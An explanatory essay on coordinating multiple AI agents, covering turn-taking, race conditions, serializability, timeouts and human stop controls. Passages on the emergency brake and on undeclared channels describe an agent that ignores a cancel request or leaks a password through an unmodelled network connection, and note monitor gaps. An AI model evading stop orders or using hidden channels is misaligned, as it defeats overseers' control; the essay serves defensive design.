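The most direct tests of turn-based pricing used human players. Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023), in *Sequential Price Setting*, tested a model that predicts prices will rise to the monopoly level when sellers set them in turn instead of simultaneously. Their laboratory results broadly supported the prediction, though some players kept their prices low. Leufkens and Peeters (2011), in *Price dynamics and collusion under short-run price commitments*, found that holding prices fixed between turns raised profits when the game ended at a random time, but had no significant effect when players knew which round was the last. An online marketplace has no announced last round, so its sellers are closer to the players whose game ended at random.

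## What do running agent systems gain and lose when actions must take turns?

Sellers that set prices have opposed interests, but agents working for the same owner can also get in each other's way. If several edit the same files or repair the same servers, one can undo another's work without either noticing. Taking turns prevents some of these accidents but slows the whole system.

### What the agent protocols fix

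The open standard Agent2Agent (A2A) carries messages between agents, and another, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. Both specify the order of steps within a single request, but not which of several agents acts first.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as a "communication turn" between a client and a remote agent, but the work runs as a task. According to the software company Svix, a task starts as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause until the client supplies information or authorisation. Version 1.0 has nine task states, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The client can watch a live stream of updates, or disconnect and receive a notification when something changes. It can also start ten tasks with ten agents at once, and no task has to wait for another.

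The Model Context Protocol (MCP) works by request and answer. Under an extension for long jobs, a server can answer a tool call with a handle instead of a result, and the client polls for the result later. The July 2026 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removed sessions, so a server no longer keeps state from earlier calls as part of one connection. If it needs to keep track of a shopping basket, for example, it gives the client a handle for the basket, which the client includes in later calls. The handle identifies the basket but doesn't stop two agents from changing it at the same time.

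The developer therefore has to add any rule about turns, and current products tend towards parallel work. OpenAI offers a beta feature in which a root agent delegates to subagents that run concurrently. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, offers agent teams in which each teammate works independently and can message the others directly.

### Counting interleavings

When agents act in a fixed rota, their steps can occur in only one order. Without a rota, two agents that each take ten steps have 20!/(10! · 10!) = 184,756 possible interleavings, or ways to merge their lists of steps into a single log. Three agents have 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.55 trillion, and testing each of these for one second would take about 176,000 years.

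This overstates the benefit of a rota, because most steps don't affect the other agents. If only two of each agent's ten steps involve anything shared, the tester only has to consider the possible orders of those steps, of which there are six for two agents and 90 for three. A rota also fixes only the order. Language models may still write different things each time, so a single order can produce many transcripts.

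A rota can even make errors more likely if its turns are too short. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to add a line to a file, which means reading the file and then writing it back with the new line. In four of the six possible interleavings, both read before either writes, so the second write erases the line the other agent just added. If a rota makes them alternate single steps, this happens every time. Alice reads, Bob reads, Alice writes, and Bob overwrites her line. The fault is easier to debug because it is easy to reproduce, but to remove it the designer has to let each agent read and write within one turn.

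Lost updates like this are common in agent systems that don't guard against them. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same record at once and silently overwrote one another in all 20 trials. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a developer who found contributions from parallel agents missing from the final record.

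### Checking first and acting later

A related error occurs when an agent checks that an action is safe, something changes, and the agent acts anyway. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a coding example in *Position*. One agent reads a file of shared functions and starts writing code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function. Both agents finish their tasks correctly, but the program no longer works.

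Ordinary software usually acts within milliseconds of checking a file. A language model may take minutes to generate its next action, and other agents can change the file several times in the meantime.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such errors in 66 tasks that involved banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was still the same. That is a count of opportunities for error, since nobody changed the data in between. The researchers then tried three defences:

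- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% in the plans the agent actually made.
- Fusing the check and the action into one tool call cut the time between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of executed runs with the weakness fell from 12% to 8%. Fusing helps most against accidental changes. If another program changes a record about once a minute, it has about a 2.8% chance of doing so within 1.70 seconds and about a 0.1% chance within 0.07 seconds. An attacker who can time the change may still succeed.

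Agents that use web browsers have the same problem when a page changes while they are deciding what to do. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten agents on such pages. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, but the price on the page rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked. In another, a pop-up appeared where the agent was about to click. Agents that selected a button by its identity in the page's code often avoided the pop-up, while those that clicked on screen coordinates hit it. All ten agents failed on at least one of the three kinds of change tested.

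No turn-taking rule could prevent these failures, because a website can change during an agent's turn. Browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while the program chooses its next action. Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed, which leaves a gap of roughly a tenth of a second.

Even a short gap between checking conditions and writing can make the check useless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, ran sixteen kinds of infrastructure operation on a database and deliberately made changes at the worst moment. When the software checked the conditions and then wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. That figure reflects how many of the test conditions were dangerous, so it doesn't estimate how often such errors happen in practice.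 When the database itself checked the conditions as part of the write, none of the 3,520 writes was unsafe.

What the database checks also matters. Many systems give each record a version number and refuse a write if the number has changed. This was safe, but it blocked 80% of the writes for which the change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit log. Checking the safety conditions directly, for instance that a file had still passed validation, blocked none of them. The software should also keep track of the version number rather than rely on the model to copy it. When Zheng and colleagues used the model's copy, one small model, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. Some of the wrong numbers happened to match the new version, so unsafe writes got through.

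### Serial results without waiting in line

For decades, databases have let thousands of customers use a bank's records at once, with the same result as if the customers had taken turns in some order. A system is called serializable if this is true of every run. An auditor who proves that the final records are correct for every possible order of turns has therefore proved it for every serializable run.

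*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that fails this test. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version of their software. One agent had to find and repair them, and another had to make a test copy of one, using whatever version that service was running. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version before the repair. The copy therefore kept the bad version, and both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the good version.

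The two classic ways to prevent this are locks and retries. With locks, an agent reserves everything it reads or writes until it finishes. Two agents can then each wait forever for something the other has locked, so the system has to cancel one and restart it. With retries, agents run without waiting, and when one finishes, the system checks whether anything that agent read has since changed. If so, the system discards the agent's work and the agent starts over.

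Both methods suit database jobs that last milliseconds but work less well for agents, which read widely and think for a long time. Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from two benchmarks and paired each with a second task designed to conflict with it. The table shows the average speed over all ten pairs, relative to running one agent at a time, and the result for the example above.

| Method | Average speed | Time for the example | Result of the example |
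|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1.00 | 50.2 seconds | Correct |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | Wrong |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Correct |
| Retries | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Correct |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Retries also used 83% more tokens than running one agent at a time, because the models had to redo so much work.

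CoAgent ranks the agents before the work starts but lets them all run at once. If an agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part. In the example, the second agent learned that the service had a new version and corrected the copy with one command, 6.4 seconds after the change. If two writes happen in the wrong order, the system undoes the lower-ranked agent's write and applies both again in the right order.

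Agents need ranks because they may never finish if they only notify each other. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. If they act in that order, x becomes 4 and y becomes 2. If they act together, both numbers become 4. Each agent then learns that the other's number has changed and corrects its own, so both become 2, then 1, and keep halving forever. With ranks, only the agent ranked second has to adjust. This keeps the useful part of a rota, its fixed order, without making any agent wait its turn.

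CoAgent holds actions that it can't undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, until every agent with an earlier rank has finished. Requiring turns for these actions seems sensible, since a wrong payment usually does more harm than a delay.

The test covered only ten pairs of agents, with ten trials of each method per pair. CoAgent also relies on the model to identify which changes matter, and the model got this wrong in five of the 100 trials. A designer who needs certainty would have to use the slower methods or find another check.

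The comparison also makes retries look worse than they would in ordinary work, because the tasks were chosen to conflict. Suppose two ten-minute jobs run at the same time, and with probability q they conflict and one has to start again at the end. The average total time is then 10 + 10q minutes, compared with 20 minutes if they take turns. With q = 0.2, retries take 12 minutes on average and use 10% more computation than taking turns. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, agents had to start again 0.95 times per trial on average, so running them at the same time could save almost no time.

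A third approach gives each coding agent its own copy of the files and merges the copies afterwards. Yang and colleagues cite results for one such system, CAID, which scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% when the agents shared a workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than several agents sharing a workspace. Other systems, described in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), reject writes based on outdated files or use data formats that merge automatically. But merging two edits to different lines can still break a program, and nobody can make a private copy of a live server that customers are using.

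Serializability also doesn't determine which order the result will match. If two agents, Alice and Bob, want the last ticket, whichever comes first in the order gets it, so an agent might gain by rushing to be first. With ten agents there are 3,628,800 possible orders. An auditor who needs to know who gets the ticket has to fix the order in advance, as CoAgent does.

### The cost of waiting

If ten agents each need 30 seconds per step and they take turns, a round takes five minutes and each agent is idle for 90% of that time. If they all act at once, the round takes 30 seconds. Turn-taking wastes less time when the agents depend on each other. A reviewer can't check a report until the writer has written it, so making the reviewer wait adds no delay.

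Anthropic's research tool combines turns with parallel work. A lead agent plans the research, sends out subagents to search, and puts their findings together. According to Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), running three to five subagents at once, each using at least three tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. Running five equally fast subagents at once could save at most 80%, so the parallel tools must have contributed too. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

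But the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish before it continued. This simplified coordination, but the lead agent couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone wrong, and the slowest one held up all the others. If four subagents need one, two, three and ten minutes, running them one after another takes 16 minutes. Running them together takes ten, but three of the four are idle for most of that time.

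In *Parallel subagents*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained about the same delay and proposed starting a new task whenever any subagent finishes. If four more tasks of the same lengths follow the four above, waiting for each group to finish takes 20 minutes in total. Starting the next ten-minute task as soon as the first subagent is free cuts the total to 11 minutes. But the lead agent then has to deal with results that arrive at unpredictable times, some based on a plan it has since changed.

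The time saved by parallel work depends mostly on how often the agents need the same things. Yang and colleagues cite MegaAgent, an older system that finished a job in 800 seconds with groups of agents working in parallel and 4,505 seconds without. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, two agents with conflicting jobs finished only about 1.5 times as fast in parallel as in sequence, even when nobody coordinated them. Two agents can gain at most a factor of two, and these fell short because one job in each pair usually took longer than the other.

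### When the turn-holder goes silent

If an agent crashes during its turn, every agent behind it waits. The usual remedy is a timeout that passes the turn to the next agent after, for example, 60 seconds. But a timeout doesn't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. Suppose 1% of healthy turns take longer than 60 seconds. Over 100 turns, there is a 63% chance that at least one working agent will lose its turn. A ten-minute timeout would interrupt fewer working agents, but every crash would stop the whole system for ten minutes.

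This problem has no complete solution in an asynchronous system. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if even one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others will eventually agree, even on a single yes or no. Choosing who gets the next turn requires such an agreement. Roughly, the proof shows that message delays can always keep the decision open. When the outcome depends on one agent's next step, the others can't tell whether that agent is slow or has crashed, so deciding without it is unsafe and waiting for it may never end.

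The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of delays. In practice, messages usually arrive soon enough for timeouts to work, and protocols that make random choices can reach agreement with probability 1. If a central scheduler assigns the turns, the agents don't have to agree among themselves. However, the scheduler may crash, and it still has to guess whether a silent agent has crashed.

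The designer can prevent damage from wrongly guessing that an agent is dead. Suppose Alice times out, Bob gets the turn, and Alice then wakes up and writes to the file as if it were still her turn. If every turn has a number and the file system rejects writes with an old number, Alice's late write has no effect. The system doesn't need to determine whether she was slow or dead. This fails for services that don't check the number, such as a payment provider that would carry out Alice's late payment as well as Bob's.

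### Stopping an agent out of turn

A person who sees an agent deleting the wrong files shouldn't have to wait for a turn to stop it. In the rota of ten agents, a stop order that joined the queue could take up to five minutes to take effect, and if the agent holding the turn never gave it up, the order would never arrive.

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar demand in October 2026. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. He also argued that the controls on what a model can access and do should be outside the model, because a company should assume that any advanced model it uses could be compromised.

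Current protocols provide part of the brake Nadella wants. A2A has a CancelTask method, and MCP's extension for long jobs has a similar one. But a cancel message is a request that the software running the agent has to act on. The brake would also have to work on an agent that ignores the message, for instance by cutting off its network access and revoking its passwords. Some set-ups don't even allow the request. Schmid points out in *How Agents Manage Other Agents* that with the simplest way of calling a subagent, the caller can't check its progress or cancel it early. Anthropic's documentation also lists shutdown among the known limitations of agent teams in Claude Code.

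Stopping an agent immediately can cause damage. If the agent has taken money out of one account and not yet put it into another, the records will be wrong. CoAgent prepares for a similar problem by making each tool save, before it acts, whatever it would need to reverse the action. A stop button could use this saved information to restore a consistent state. But the agent should stop before the cleanup begins, because having to finish the cleanup first would give it another reason to keep going.

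Stop orders needn't make the system much harder to analyse. A model's thinking changes nothing outside the model until it calls a tool, so the auditor can add a turn before every tool call in which the human either stops the agent or does nothing. The game is still turn-based and gains at most one state per tool call. This is accurate as long as each tool call is short. A call that starts an hour-long script needs a separate way to stop the script, because it will keep running after the agent has stopped.

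### Actions outside the channel

A proof about a turn-based model covers only the actions in the model. Suppose an auditor proves that two agents who exchange messages in turn can't leak a password. If one of them can also open a network connection, which the model omits, it can leak the password while the other has the turn, even though the proof is correct for the model.

Guarantees for running systems also cover only what has been declared or detected. CoAgent's proof assumes that agents touch shared data only through registered tools, each with a declared list of what it reads and writes. Lyu and colleagues note that *S-Bus*, which tries to infer what agents have read from their network traffic, missed 74% of the reads in one coding test. If a system has no record that an agent read something, it can't warn the agent when that information changes. Zheng and colleagues' condition checks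 stopped every dangerous change of the kinds they had declared in advance, but missed all five hazards they hadn't declared.

The obvious remedy is to close the other channels, but this can make agents less useful. Many rely on a command line that lets them do almost anything, which also makes their actions hard to track. Lyu and colleagues replaced it with a second agent that built new tools on request and could examine the system but not change it. Over 71 server-maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools. Twelve of them could change the system, and each of those had a working way to undo the change. Agents limited to these tools solved 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a free command line. The improvement probably came from the list of tools rather than the restriction, since the list gave agents hints about what to check, such as which network ports each service used. Still,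 the experiment suggests that closing the channel need not reduce performance much, at least for routine work of this kind.

An auditor can't close every channel. Websites change, customers send emails, and people edit files while agents are working on them. The auditor can model such events as moves by an opponent who may act at any time. This gives a weaker guarantee about a more realistic system, and loses much of the simplicity that turns were supposed to provide.

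### What the timing of a turn reveals

The timing of a move can reveal information in a way the model leaves out. If Ada covers her coin before the Devil makes his call, the order makes no difference as long as the coin stays covered. But suppose Ada is a program that takes two seconds to choose Heads and three to choose Tails. A Devil with a clock can tell which she chose without seeing the coin, and the value of the game to her falls from 1/2 to 0.

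Sune Jakobsen, Troels Sørensen and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2016 that for some games, no timetable can prevent such leaks completely. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two reviewing agents examines a document first, and neither agent is supposed to know whether it goes first. The order depends on the toss, so at least one agent must act at a different time for heads than for tails. If that agent knows the timetable and the time, it learns something about the toss.

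The designer can reduce the leak by starting at a random time. Suppose the first reviewer acts in a minute chosen at random from 1 to 100, and the second acts one minute later. A reviewer called in minute 1 knows it is first, and one called in minute 101 knows it is second. In any other minute, both positions are equally likely. Each reviewer therefore has a 1% chance of learning its position. To reduce this to 0.1%, the designer has to spread the starting times over 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

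Jakobsen and colleagues prove that a designer can make the leak as small as desired in any game where players don't forget what they knew. But for some games, the time needed grows as a tower of powers, like 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, whose height increases with the number of players, so these games can't be run in practice with more than a few agents.

Language models may be bad at exploiting these leaks. The GPT-5.1 agents that negotiated against a clock mostly failed to keep track of the time. But the software around a model can easily read a timestamp and put it into the prompt.

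Simultaneous sealed moves are easier to protect, because the platform can hold them until a fixed deadline, as in a batch auction. Every round then lasts until the deadline, even if all the agents finish early. An agent that misses the deadline still reveals that it was slow, unless the platform fills in a default answer that looks like any other.
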